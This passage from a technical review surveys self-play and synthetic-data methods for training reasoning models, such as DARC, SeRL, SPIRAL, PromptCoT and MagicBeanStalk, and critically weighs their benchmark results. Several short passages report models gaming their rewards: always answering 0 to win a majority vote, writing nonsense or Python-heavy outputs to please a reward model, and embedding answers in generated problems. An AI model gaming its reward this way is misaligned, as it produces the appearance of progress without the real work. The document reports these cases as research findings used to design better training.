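1. **Train the proposer.** It receives a document and a target success rate $\tau$ of 80%, 50% or 20%. A frozen base model attempts the question, and if its success rate is $\hat s$, the proposer earns $1 - |\hat s - \tau|$. It earns −1 if a judge model finds that the question has no basis in the document.
2. **Write the questions.** The proposer, now frozen, writes up to 60,000 multiple-choice questions.
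3. **Train the solver, from easy questions to hard ones.** A copy of the current solver reads the document, and a vote among eight of its answers gives the pseudo-label. The solver in training sees only the question.

DARC's proposer doesn't adapt to the solver's progress, so DARC is closer to a question-synthesis pipeline than to adversarial self-play. It still outscored the self-play systems it was compared with. Over nine benchmarks, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 41.9 to 52.2 and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.9 to 56.3. SPICE reached 50.2 and 53.9 when Fan and colleagues reran it, but its published scores on the same benchmarks average 51.4 and 55.4. Using the published scores would cut DARC's lead from about two points to about one.

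The questions also didn't need to be tailored to a particular solver. The 8B model scored 70.9 in mathematics when trained on questions from the 4B model's proposer, compared with 71.1 when trained on questions from its own proposer.

Much of the benefit may come from the documents themselves. As a control, Fan and colleagues trained the 4B model to predict the next token of the same documents, without any questions. Its mathematics average rose from 53.1 to 62.9, while DARC reached 66.7. On this model, then, the questions and rewards added about four points beyond ordinary training on the text. They added more on the 8B model, where the control gained 2.2 points and DARC gained 7.8. SPICE has no such control.

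Letting the labelling copy read the document did not reliably improve its accuracy. When the document changed Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy, it raised it only 50.9% of the time, and 39.2% of the time when the document was long. Still, withholding the document from the labelling copy lowered scores by 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning. DARC also discards questions on which less than 30% of the answers agree, but this filter removes very little because, with eight answers and four options, agreement falls below 30% only if every option gets exactly two votes.

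### SeRL: 500 human questions without answers

Human examples can guide the proposer towards useful questions without supplying the facts for each one. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from 500 questions in the MATH training set, spread evenly over its difficulty levels. The model sees a few of these questions alongside some it wrote recently, and writes new ones in the same style. As in R-Zero, a vote among the model's answers determines the reward.

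SeRL is self-play only in a loose sense, because no reward trains the proposer. Instead, it controls difficulty with a filter like R-Zero's, based on how often the solver's answers agree. It also removes near-duplicates, questions of unsuitable length and questions that mention pictures.

Fang and colleagues compare SeRL with training on all 7,500 MATH questions and their correct answers. Training on the labelled set raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on five mathematics tests from 47.3 to 53.8. SeRL reached 52.8 after one round and 54.7 after three, but the labelled run had only one round. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SeRL finished at 71.0, compared with 69.6 for the labelled run. That lead comes from TabMWP, a test of word problems about tables, and both methods average 68.9 on the other four tests.

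Correct answers made little difference in this setting. When Fang and colleagues kept the 7,500 human questions but replaced the answers with majority votes, the Llama model scored 49.8 on MATH500, compared with 49.7 with the correct answers. SeRL's results are therefore good evidence that 500 questions can replace 7,500 of the same kind, but weaker evidence about subjects where the majority vote is often wrong.

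The vote was also easy to exploit. Without the difficulty filter, the Llama model learned to end its solutions with the answer 0, so its attempts agreed and earned the full reward. Its MATH500 score fell to 11.6, compared with 52.6 for the full system. Even with the filter, the accuracy of a 16-answer vote didn't keep rising from round to round. Fang and colleagues conclude that training mostly teaches the model to give in one attempt an answer it could already reach by voting. The human questions keep the topics sensible but don't correct the model's mistakes.

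### R-Few: human questions with answers

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R-Few, which adds human questions and answers to R-Zero. The examples come from WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions from the web, and R-Few uses either 1% or 5% of them (about 2,300 or 11,600). The proposer gets zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question, and its reward is the same as R-Zero's. The solver trains on the human and generated questions that it solves 30% to 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

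The table compares R-Few with General-Reasoner, which other researchers trained on the full set. The scores are averages over the same nine benchmarks used for DARC.

| Method | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

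With 5% of the examples, R-Few scores slightly higher than training on the full set for the larger model, but 3.6 points lower for the smaller one. SPICE uses no human questions, and its published scores of 51.4 and 55.4 are in the same range.

It is hard to tell how much of R-Few's result comes from self-play. None of its ablations trains the solver on the 11,600 human questions alone, which is not a small set for RLVR, since DAPO used 17,000. The ablations do support training the proposer, since without that training the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 and its general average from 38.9 to 37.4.

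The examples also give developers some control over what the model learns. When Yu and colleagues drew them from a single subject, scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, usually rose most in that subject. R-Few's questions also stayed about the same length during training, while R-Zero's grew extremely long.

### Language Self-Play: question-setting as a zero-sum game

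*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) treats the proposer and solver as players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The system trains a model to follow instructions, and a separate reward model scores the responses. The proposer's reward is $-V(q)$, where $V(q)$ is the solver's average score on instruction $q$.

This reward rises as the solver does worse, so the proposer can get the highest reward by writing an impossible or meaningless instruction. Absolute Zero, by contrast, gives the proposer no reward for a task that the solver never solves. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages such instructions, but Kuba and colleagues found that some runs still degenerated into nonsense. The solver also learned to answer most instructions in Python, because an early reward model scored such answers highly.

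Their remedy is a quality score of up to seven points, which the original model awards for such things as a clear instruction and a useful response. The proposer now earns $-V(q) + V_Q(q)$, where $V_Q(q)$ is the average quality score, and the solver's reward also includes the quality score. A nonsensical instruction still lowers $V(q)$, but it also lowers the quality score. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players gain from a sensible exchange.

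Kuba and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compared their responses with those of the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Against itself, the original model would win a third of the time and tie or lose the rest. Self-play won 40.6% of comparisons with the quality score and 40.1% without it, while ordinary GRPO on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%. The quality score mattered more when self-play started from the GRPO model, whose win rate rose to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it. AlpacaEval tests instruction-following, so these results are only indirect evidence about reasoning.

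### SPIRAL: games with fixed rules

A game with fixed rules needs no quality score, because a player can't win by writing nonsense. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Nobody writes questions, and one model plays both sides, receiving 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its opponent improves as it does, so its win rate against a recent version of itself stays just above 50%.

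SPIRAL compares each result with the average for the same game and player position, because moving first can be an advantage. Absolute Zero does much the same for each role and task type. When Liu and colleagues removed these averages from SPIRAL, the model stopped writing out its reasoning before each move, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

Training only on games with the full method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0 to 44.5. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B raised the score to 39.7. Playing against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, also helped less than self-play, even though the model learned to win 62.5% of those games.

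Training on Kuhn poker alone was enough to reach a score of 43.4. The game has only three cards and little strategy to learn, so the benefit presumably comes from more general habits. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in the model's writing. In samples from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These frequencies are consistent with habits carrying over from games to mathematics, but they don't prove it.

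The gains were much smaller for models with more previous training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a 7B model already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained 1.4. Base models may improve partly because they learn to finish an answer in the required format, which accounted for most of one gain in the Self-Questioning Language Models experiments.

### GameSmith: games written by a model

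SPIRAL depends on people to write its games. In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the games inside fixed templates. The model supplies the rules for legal moves and winning, while code it can't change assigns the rewards and hides each player's private information.

A program can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. GameSmith therefore gives the written description to a second model from a different family, which programs the game again without seeing the first version. The system plays both versions with the same random seeds and rejects the game if any result differs. This process produced 26 new games. The collection has 336 variants, including SPIRAL's three games and many changes to rules, board sizes and notation.

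GameSmith first trains a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning and moves of Qwen3-32B as it plays the games against itself. Li and colleagues compared this with imitation of the same teacher on SPIRAL's three games and on non-game problems, using the same number of tokens each time. The non-game set covered logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics, and included only solutions with the correct answer. The last column shows results after GameSmith's second stage, reinforcement learning through self-play. Scores are averages over 13 benchmarks.

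| Model | Before training | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Three models scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher after training on GameSmith's games than after training on the non-game problems. Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher with the non-game problems than with GameSmith's games, and SPIRAL's games left it slightly worse than before training. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 with GameSmith's games and 40.6 with the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics.

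The variety of games mattered more than the number of recorded games. With the number of recorded games held constant, increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all 29 families, the score levelled off after about 1,000 recorded games.

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. On Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play another 2.4. Self-play on so many variants needed a new way to estimate the average result, because the model rarely plays any one variant often enough for SPIRAL's separate averages to be reliable. GameSmith combines results from the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size, and adjusts for the strength of the player's position. With SPIRAL's averages, self-play added only 0.2 points.

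The final column isn't an equal comparison, because the non-game problems had no reinforcement learning stage. Ordinary RLVR trains on problems with known answers, although Li and colleagues write that annotated data has no further use at that stage.

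## How do question-synthesis pipelines produce large problem sets?

Question-synthesis pipelines don't have to supply problems during a training run, so their designers can use several large models, check each question in more than one way and throw most of the output away. For example, Reflection AI gathered several million checkable tasks for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, from open datasets, vendors and its own pipelines, and kept nearly one million (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

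Most pipelines collect seed material, generate questions from it, attach answers, filter the questions by difficulty, and remove duplicates and anything that overlaps with the tests, and errors can enter at every stage.

### Seeds and questions

Pipelines usually generate questions from existing problems, so the new sets have the same gaps. For example, open mathematics collections contain mostly competition-style questions. To cover university topics, Reflection AI had a model design a graduate course in each of 38 areas, such as measure theory, and list the concepts taught in each module. The model then wrote questions that combined a few of these concepts, either from one module or from different courses.

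Science forums contain expert questions, but the posts have no reference answers, and many ask for an explanation or depend on earlier messages. Reflection AI's pipeline turns a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk into a question whose short answer is the formula for a disk of mass M and radius R, and it takes that answer from the replies. *Golden Goose* (2026) likewise makes training tasks from web text that contains reasoning but no checkable answer.

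Some generated questions are flawed because they refer to a missing figure, leave out an assumption, contradict themselves or allow more than one reading. Others are too easy to guess, such as yes/no questions or questions about the rank of a small matrix. Reflection AI removes guessable questions because a model rewarded for guessing may stop working out the answer. Its university mathematics pipeline also makes the generator solve its own question and revise it if there is a shortcut of one or two lines.

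### Answers

A pipeline can label new questions by majority vote or with unit tests, or it can rewrite an existing problem in a way that should leave the answer unchanged. In *ReSyn*, a model writes programs that generate questions and check the answers, so individual questions don't need labels.

Reflection AI looks for wrong reference answers by having a model review them or work them out again with tools. In its strictest check, several solvers derive the answer independently, and the question is kept only if they agree. This check probably also removes some sound but difficult questions, since solvers disagree more often on those.

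Even a correct reference answer can lead to wrong rewards. If the reference is 3.5 m/s, a judge model may accept 3.51 m/s one time and reject it another. A solver that takes gravitational acceleration as 9.81 m/s² instead of 9.8 may also get a slightly different result. Reflection AI therefore rewrote such questions to state the units, the precision and any constants. It also found that a standard program for comparing mathematical answers rejected some right answers and accepted some wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* analyzed faulty checkers and showed that both kinds of error slow GRPO.

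### Difficulty, duplicates and test overlap

To measure difficulty, a pipeline has a model attempt each question several times. The measured difficulty depends on the model and on how long its answers can be. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a set of mathematics problems on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The model failed every attempt at 33.1% of the problems when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, but at only 10.6% when the limit was 64,000.

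For duplicates, Reflection AI breaks each question into overlapping runs of seven characters and compares the resulting sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of runs in the two questions. A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The company removes a training question that scores at least 0.95 against another training question, or 0.80 against a test question. The lower threshold for test questions catches looser copies, but the method compares only text, so it can miss paraphrases and translations. For example, "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" and "Find the number of factors of 360" are the same problem, yet they share few runs of seven characters.

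### PromptCoT 2.0: concepts, then a rationale, then a problem

A model that receives only a list of concepts often writes a vague or incomplete problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCoT*, added an intermediate step. (This group, led by Xueliang Zhao of the University of Hong Kong, is separate from the one behind Absolute Zero.) Before writing the problem, the model writes a rationale, an account of how a teacher might design a problem from those concepts. In symbols,

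$$p(x \mid \mathbf{c}) = \sum_z p(z \mid \mathbf{c})\, p(x \mid z, \mathbf{c})$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the set of concepts, $z$ a rationale and $x$ the problem. The probability of a problem is a sum over every rationale that could have led to it. Each term multiplies the probability of the rationale, given the concepts, by the probability of the problem, given both. The rationale is hidden in the statistical sense, because published problems don't come with a record of how their authors designed them.

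The first version of PromptCoT used hand-written prompts and covered only mathematics. *PromptCoT 2.0*, from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), trains two models instead and adds programming. The seed problems are 6,365 mathematics problems from the competition site AoPS and 9,221 programming problems from Codeforces. Four existing language models identify the concepts behind each problem and reconstruct a rationale. The models are prompted to give enough detail that another teacher following the steps would arrive at the identical problem.

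These examples give both models their initial training, which Zhao and colleagues call the cold start. The rationale model takes the concepts and the finished problem, and writes a rationale for how someone might have got from the concepts to the problem. The problem generator takes only the concepts, and writes a rationale followed by a problem. Summing over every possible rationale is impossible, so the two models take turns training, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM).

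1. **Expectation step.** The rationale model writes eight rationales for a seed problem, and each gets the score $\log p(x \mid z, \mathbf{c}) + \log p(z \mid \mathbf{c})$ from the problem generator. The rationale model then trains on the best of the eight.
2. **Maximization step.** The updated rationale model writes a rationale for each seed problem. The problem generator trains to produce that rationale and the problem from the concepts alone.

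The first term of the score is high when the rationale makes the problem easy to predict, so a rationale that copied out the problem would do very well on it. The second term lowers the score of such a rationale, because the generator would be unlikely to produce it from the concepts alone. The score doesn't measure whether a new problem is difficult, or even whether it has an answer. The loop trains the generator to imitate how people might have designed competition problems, and any difficulty comes from that imitation.

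Zhao and colleagues tested the loop by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's solutions to the generated problems. Removing the loop lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 65.6% to 59.0%, while removing the cold start lowered it to 63.9%. The loop also mattered more than the cold start on four of the other five benchmarks. This was supervised fine-tuning, where the student copies the teacher's solution whether or not it is right. The experiment is good evidence that the loop produces more useful questions for imitation, but it does not show how much the loop helps in reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on the reference answer.

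### One problem from concepts to label

One example from Zhao and colleagues starts from five concepts, including the sum of a number's divisors, cumulative sums, and whether a number is odd or even.

The rationale defines $f(n)$ as the sum of the divisors of $n$, and $F(n)$ as $f(1) + f(2) + \dots + f(n)$. The proposed question is how many values of $n$ up to 2005 make $F(n)$ odd. The rationale also includes a check that the question has a manageable solution. $f(k)$ is odd only when $k$ is a square or twice a square, so $F(n)$ is odd exactly when $\lfloor\sqrt{n}\rfloor + \lfloor\sqrt{n/2}\rfloor$ is odd, and counting the cases gives 1,018. The finished problem contains the definitions, the example $F(4) = 1 + 3 + 4 + 7 = 15$ and the question, but not this reasoning.

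The rationale already contains an answer, but the labels in the reinforcement learning training set come from a vote among eight attempts by another model. This is a useful precaution because the final wording of a question can differ from the plan. Here, 2005 is one of the 1,018 values, so the correct answer would be 1,017 if the question said "below 2005".

The problem resembles a question on the 2005 AIME, which also asks when a cumulative sum is odd for $n$ up to 2005 but uses the number of divisors instead of their sum. To keep test questions out of the training set, Zhao and colleagues remove generated problems that share a run of 13 words with them, but such a check would probably miss this kind of resemblance. They also show that their collection lies apart from other datasets when a language model converts the problems to vectors. However, they compare one average vector per dataset,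 which doesn't show whether individual problems closely resemble old ones.

### Are the problems difficult or faulty?

To measure difficulty, Zhao and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of five datasets and counted how often Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave the same answer as GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied the reference answers.

| Dataset | Qwen's agreement with the reference | Tokens GPT-OSS used per problem |
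|---|---|---|
| OpenR1 | 32.3% | 7,128 |
| OpenMathReasoning | 28.9% | 18,437 |
| PromptCoT 1.0 | 24.7% | 29,426 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 21.3% | 30,054 |
| PromptCoT 2.0 | 18.5% | 37,373 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that PromptCoT 2.0 has the hardest problems. But agreement with the reference answers also falls when a reference is wrong or a question has no definite answer, and they report no human check for either. If PromptCoT 2.0's problems were exactly as hard as those in OpenThoughts3 but 13% of them had faulty references, agreement would fall from 21.3% to 18.5%, which is the whole observed difference. Explaining the gap with OpenR1 this way would require a fault rate of 43%, which seems too high. The token counts don't rule out faulty problems, because a model may also reason at length when a question makes no sense.

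A fault rate of 13% would not be unusual. Lu and colleagues had three leading models examine 150 of the team's own synthetic mathematics problems. All three models rejected the reference answers to 8% of the problems, and a majority confirmed only 80%. The models may have failed on some sound but difficult problems, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 8% and 20%. Strong models improved after training on a mixture that included PromptCoT 2.0's problems, which is some indirect evidence that many of those problems are sound.

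Reflection AI has a better way to distinguish hard questions from faulty questions or grading. A model attempts each rewritten forum question several times, and a reviewing model then examines the question, the reference answer and the attempts. If several attempts agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is probably wrong. If a rejected answer makes sense under another reading, the question is ambiguous. If equivalent answers received different grades, the grading is inconsistent. Only the remaining failures count as real difficulty. Reflection AI also discards mathematics and science questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, since extra ability should not make a sound question harder. It doesn't report how much each filter contributes.

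### Two meanings of "self-play"

PromptCoT 2.0 uses the term "self-play" to mean training on a fixed set of questions. The model attempts each question eight times, and an attempt counts as right if it matches the reference answer or passes the unit tests. Questions that the model solves at least half the time are removed. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the right attempts more probable relative to the wrong ones. In the example above, if three attempts gave 1,018 and five gave something else, the three would be the preferred answers.

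Unlike in adversarial self-play, no proposer adapts the questions as the solver improves. Zhao and colleagues note that their method, unlike Absolute Zero, doesn't train question-writing and problem-solving together. A later version for the ICML conference, *Scaling Prompt Synthesis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, renames the method PromptScale but keeps the term "self-play".

They also describe this training as working without stronger teachers. The model learns from its own solutions, but other models supply the answers. The votes came from a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family for the 4-billion-parameter solver, and from GPT-OSS-120B for the 30-billion-parameter solver. Qwen3-32B wrote three or four unit tests for each synthetic programming problem.

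### SynthRL: harder versions of easy problems

A pipeline that varies existing problems can try to keep their answers, so that it doesn't need a vote to determine new ones. *SynthRL* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics questions with images. It starts from 8,072 questions and has the model to be trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, attempt each one 16 times. The model has little left to learn from questions it gets right at least 12 times, so these become the seeds for new variants.

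Gemini-2.5-Flash receives the image and the question and writes a harder version meant to have the same answer. It isn't given the answer, which discourages it from working backwards to a superficial paraphrase. The 7B model then attempts the new question 16 times. The pipeline keeps the question if at least four attempts reach the original answer and at least two fewer succeed than on the original question. This produced 3,380 new questions. On average, the model solved the selected original questions 15.1 times out of 16 and the new versions 6.3 times.

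The two conditions can't guarantee near-perfect correctness, although Wu and colleagues say the verification does. If a rewrite accidentally changes the correct answer, the model might give the new, correct answer 11 times and the old one five times. The question would pass both conditions, and training would penalize the 11 correct attempts. Reflection AI's review of the attempts could catch this case, because most of the attempts agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

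Adding the new questions to the seeds raised accuracy on three tests of visual mathematics, by 1.9 points on MathVerse, 2.0 on WeMath and 1.3 on DynaMath, over training on the seeds alone. For every run, Wu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, and the differences are small enough for the choice of checkpoint to matter.

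### SvS: rewriting problems during training

In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrite problems during training instead of beforehand. Their method, self-play with variational problem synthesis (SvS), is between a pipeline and adversarial self-play. The original problems and answers come from a curated set, but the solver writes the new versions and earns rewards for them.

In each round, the solver attempts the original problems. If its success rate on a problem is low but not zero, it receives one of its own correct solutions, without the problem, and writes new problems that fit that solution. It then attempts the new problems, with the original answer as the reference. The update trains the solver on its attempts at both the original and new problems, and on writing the new ones.

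At first, Liang and colleagues rewarded any new problem for which at least one attempt reached the original answer. The model learned to include heavy hints in its problems, or even the answer itself. They then rewarded only problems with a moderate success rate, which rules out both problems that give away the answer and problems that no attempt solves.

The rule can't ensure that the answer stays the same. For example, the original question might ask how many positive divisors 360 has, which is 24, and the new version might ask how many rectangles someone can make using all 360 square tiles. The answer is still 24 if a 4-by-90 rectangle and a 90-by-4 rectangle count separately, but 12 if they don't. If the question doesn't specify which, 12 is a reasonable answer but is marked wrong in training.

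Liang and colleagues compared SvS with other ways of training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on DAPO's 17,000 problems. The scores are averages over six competition benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| RLVR for longer, to match the amount of data in SvS | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| RLVR with extra attempts at hard problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| SvS applied to easier problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
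| SvS | 27.9 | 53.1 |

Longer training accounts for 2.1 of the 5.4 points that SvS gains in pass@1. For pass@32, extra attempts at the hard problems give 6.3 of the 8.5 points without any new questions, though with somewhat lower pass@1. So the new problems help, but much of the pass@32 gain seems to come from more attempts at hard problems.

SvS also made the model worse at some other tests. Every answer in the DAPO set is a whole number, while answers in MATH500 take many forms. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.6% after SvS and 87.0% after ordinary RLVR. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answers raised the SvS score to 88.6%, but Liang and colleagues report no ordinary RLVR run on the enlarged set. Practice at writing problems seems to limit the loss on tests with other kinds of answers. With only a fifth of the problem-writing examples in each update, scores held up on tests with whole-number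 answers but were much lower on the others.

### MagicBeanStalk: new problems from unsolved ones

SynthRL starts from problems that the model usually solves, SvS from problems that it sometimes solves, and Lu and colleagues from problems that it never solves. Lu and colleagues pooled about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times. The model solved most of them every time, had mixed results on only 12.2%, and failed every attempt on 6.3%. An ordinary difficulty filter would discard the problems it always failed.

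The direct approach is to show a strong model a problem with its solution and ask for variations. Lu and colleagues found that this often produced shallow rewrites. MagicBeanStalk first breaks the problem into parts.

1. A strong teacher model solves the problem and breaks it into as many as three easier ones that teach the necessary skills. A weaker model, which initially fails the original problem, tries again with the easier problems and their solutions as examples. If its accuracy doesn't improve, the teacher tries another breakdown.
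2. The process repeats on the easier problems, to a depth of three levels.
3. The teacher writes harder variants of the simplest problems, then combines them level by level into a new problem with the same structure as the original.
4. A new problem enters the training set only if the model to be trained solves it on some attempts but not all, and finishes at least one correct solution within the length limit.

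MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable new problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 unsolved problems, compared with 43.8% for direct variation on the same set. GPT-5.6 then rated samples of the new problems on whether they were truly new and whether they still required the original reasoning. Only 19.7% of the sampled MagicBeanStalk problems scored well on both, compared with 3.0% for direct variation.

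To compare the methods, Lu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on equal amounts of data from each. Its average on four competition benchmarks was 65.3 after training on the seeds, 63.9 with direct variations and 69.2 with MagicBeanStalk. The seeds for this comparison included problems the model could already solve sometimes, because it would have learned nothing from training only on problems it never solved.

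The benefit of training on MagicBeanStalk's problems depends heavily on how many tokens the model may write. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, full training on these problems raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8, while training on the best filtered subset of the existing problems raised it to 67.0. With 32,000 tokens, the untrained model reached 75.9 and the trained one 77.4, so much of the gain at the shorter limit probably came from learning to finish sooner. On a harder set of 47 competition problems, however, the advantage persisted at 32,000 tokens. The untrained model solved 16.2%, the model trained on direct variations 20.6%, and the model trained on MagicBeanStalk's problems 27.1%.

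## What do puzzle generators offer, and how far does training on logic carry over?

A puzzle generator can start from an answer and build the question around it, whereas a question-synthesis pipeline usually writes the question first and then has to find the answer. The generator therefore doesn't need a vote or a teacher model to produce a label. Once written, the program can generate thousands of puzzles with almost no further work or expense. But few people want a reasoning model for solving puzzles such as Sudoku, so the value of these puzzles depends largely on whether training on them improves other kinds of reasoning, especially mathematics.

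### One puzzle from solution to reward

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which. *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that picks the characters' identities first and then derives statements to fit them.

1. **Pick a solution.** The program decides at random that Ana and Cara are knights and Ben is a knave.
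2. **Derive the clues.** Knights need true statements and knaves false ones. Ana says that Ben is a knave, Ben says that Cara is a knave, and Cara says that Ana is a knight.
3. **Check for other solutions.** The program tries all eight combinations and finds that two fit, because the statements also work if Ben is the only knight. It gives Cara a different true statement, that Ana and Ben are of different kinds, and now only the original solution fits.
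4. **Check the model's answer.** The verifier compares the answer with the stored solution, or tests every statement against the identities that the model gives.

The model can solve the finished puzzle by deducing that Ana and Ben must be of different kinds, whether or not Ana is lying. Cara's statement is therefore true, so Ben's is false and Ana's is true.

Adding characters or indirect statements makes the puzzle harder. Extra characters also lower the chance that a random guess is right, from one in eight with three characters to about one in a thousand with ten. In another of Wong and colleagues' puzzles, the model only has to say whether a network is connected. A model that guesses at random will be right half the time, so the question looks ideally difficult by the measures described earlier, even though the updates reward only lucky guesses.

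Sudoku generators fill the whole grid, then remove digits for as long as a solver still finds only one solution. A generator can instead choose random constraints first and then search for a solution. *PuzzleClone* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the solution in most cases, because many random combinations of constraints have no solution.

A trainer can raise the difficulty as the model improves. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tried this with *REASONING GYM*, their library of more than 100 generators. They taught a 3B model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones whenever performance passed 70%. The model learned faster and finished better than one trained on all lengths from the start. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, using a much smaller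 model of 107 million parameters. For a fixed amount of training, mixing all the difficulty levels beat moving from easy to hard in stages. They suggest the model partly forgot each stage when it moved on.

### Faulty checkers and duplicate puzzles

The labels are only as reliable as the code that produces them. Enigmata, a popular collection, has 36 families of puzzles in seven categories, which *SAT-RL* (2026) lists as arithmetic, cryptography, graphs, grids, logic, search and sequential puzzles. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several repairs to it. In two families, the checker accepted only one stored solution, although others were valid. The researchers also removed the crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters.

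The supply of puzzles can also run out. Xiong and colleagues generated 100,000 variants of one puzzle with a narrow range of values, and only about 3,300 were different. Duplicates were most common among easy puzzles, which have fewer possible variations.

A more basic limit is that a program that generates knights-and-knaves puzzles can't produce geometry problems. People can only widen the range by writing more programs, and *RLVE* (2025) has a suite of 400. Ordinary software can do many of the suite's tasks, such as sorting a list, faster and more reliably than a model. The suite includes them because the model may learn something from working through the steps.

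### SynLogic

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) built *SynLogic*, a set of 35 tasks including Sudoku, ciphers and cryptarithms (sums in which letters stand for digits). They used other models to set the range of difficulty. The upper limit was the hardest setting at which DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini could still solve some puzzles within ten attempts. At the lower limit, ordinary chat models solved at most half of the puzzles.

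The researchers generated 33,000 puzzles for a 32B model and 16,000 easier ones for a 7B model. They dropped eight tasks, including Minesweeper, from the 7B model's set because it never learned to solve any of those puzzles, even at the easier settings.

The table compares the trained models with their base models and with Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions. KOR-Bench is a reasoning benchmark that depends as little as possible on prior knowledge.

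| Model | KOR-Bench | BBEH | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 11.6 | 3.8 | 64.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.6 | 12.4 | 76.4 | 6.3 |
| SynLogic-7B | 48.1 | 8.0 | 71.8 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 10.9 | 3.3 | 68.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 54.7 | 17.5 | 82.2 | 10.0 |
| SynLogic-32B | 62.2 | 25.5 | 82.0 | 19.6 |

The gains over the base models are large, but some of them probably come from learning to follow instructions and format answers. Compared with the instruction-tuned models, the 32B version does much better in logic and about as well on MATH500, while the 7B version does worse on BBEH and MATH500. The logic tests are also close to the training tasks, because Liu, Fan and colleagues took many of the 35 tasks from the benchmarks themselves, including BBEH, and wrote new generators for them. No test puzzle appears in the training data, but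 the model has practised the same kinds of puzzle.

### Mixing logic with mathematics

In another experiment, Liu, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 17,000 logic puzzles mixed with DAPO's 17,000 mathematics questions, and compared it with a model trained on the mathematics alone. After the same number of steps, the two models had similar averages on three mathematics benchmarks, although the mixed-data model had seen about half as many mathematics questions. It also scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench. Mixing puzzles with programming problems produced a similar pattern.

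Liu, Fan and colleagues conclude that mixing makes training more efficient. It reduces the number of mathematics questions needed, which is useful if those are scarce, but not the amount of training, because both models attempted the same total number of questions. The mixed model scores higher after equal numbers of mathematics questions, but by then it has had about twice as many updates.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the puzzles improved the model's mathematics at all, because half as many mathematics questions per step might have been enough without them. A run with half-sized batches of mathematics and no puzzles would test this, but the paper doesn't include one.

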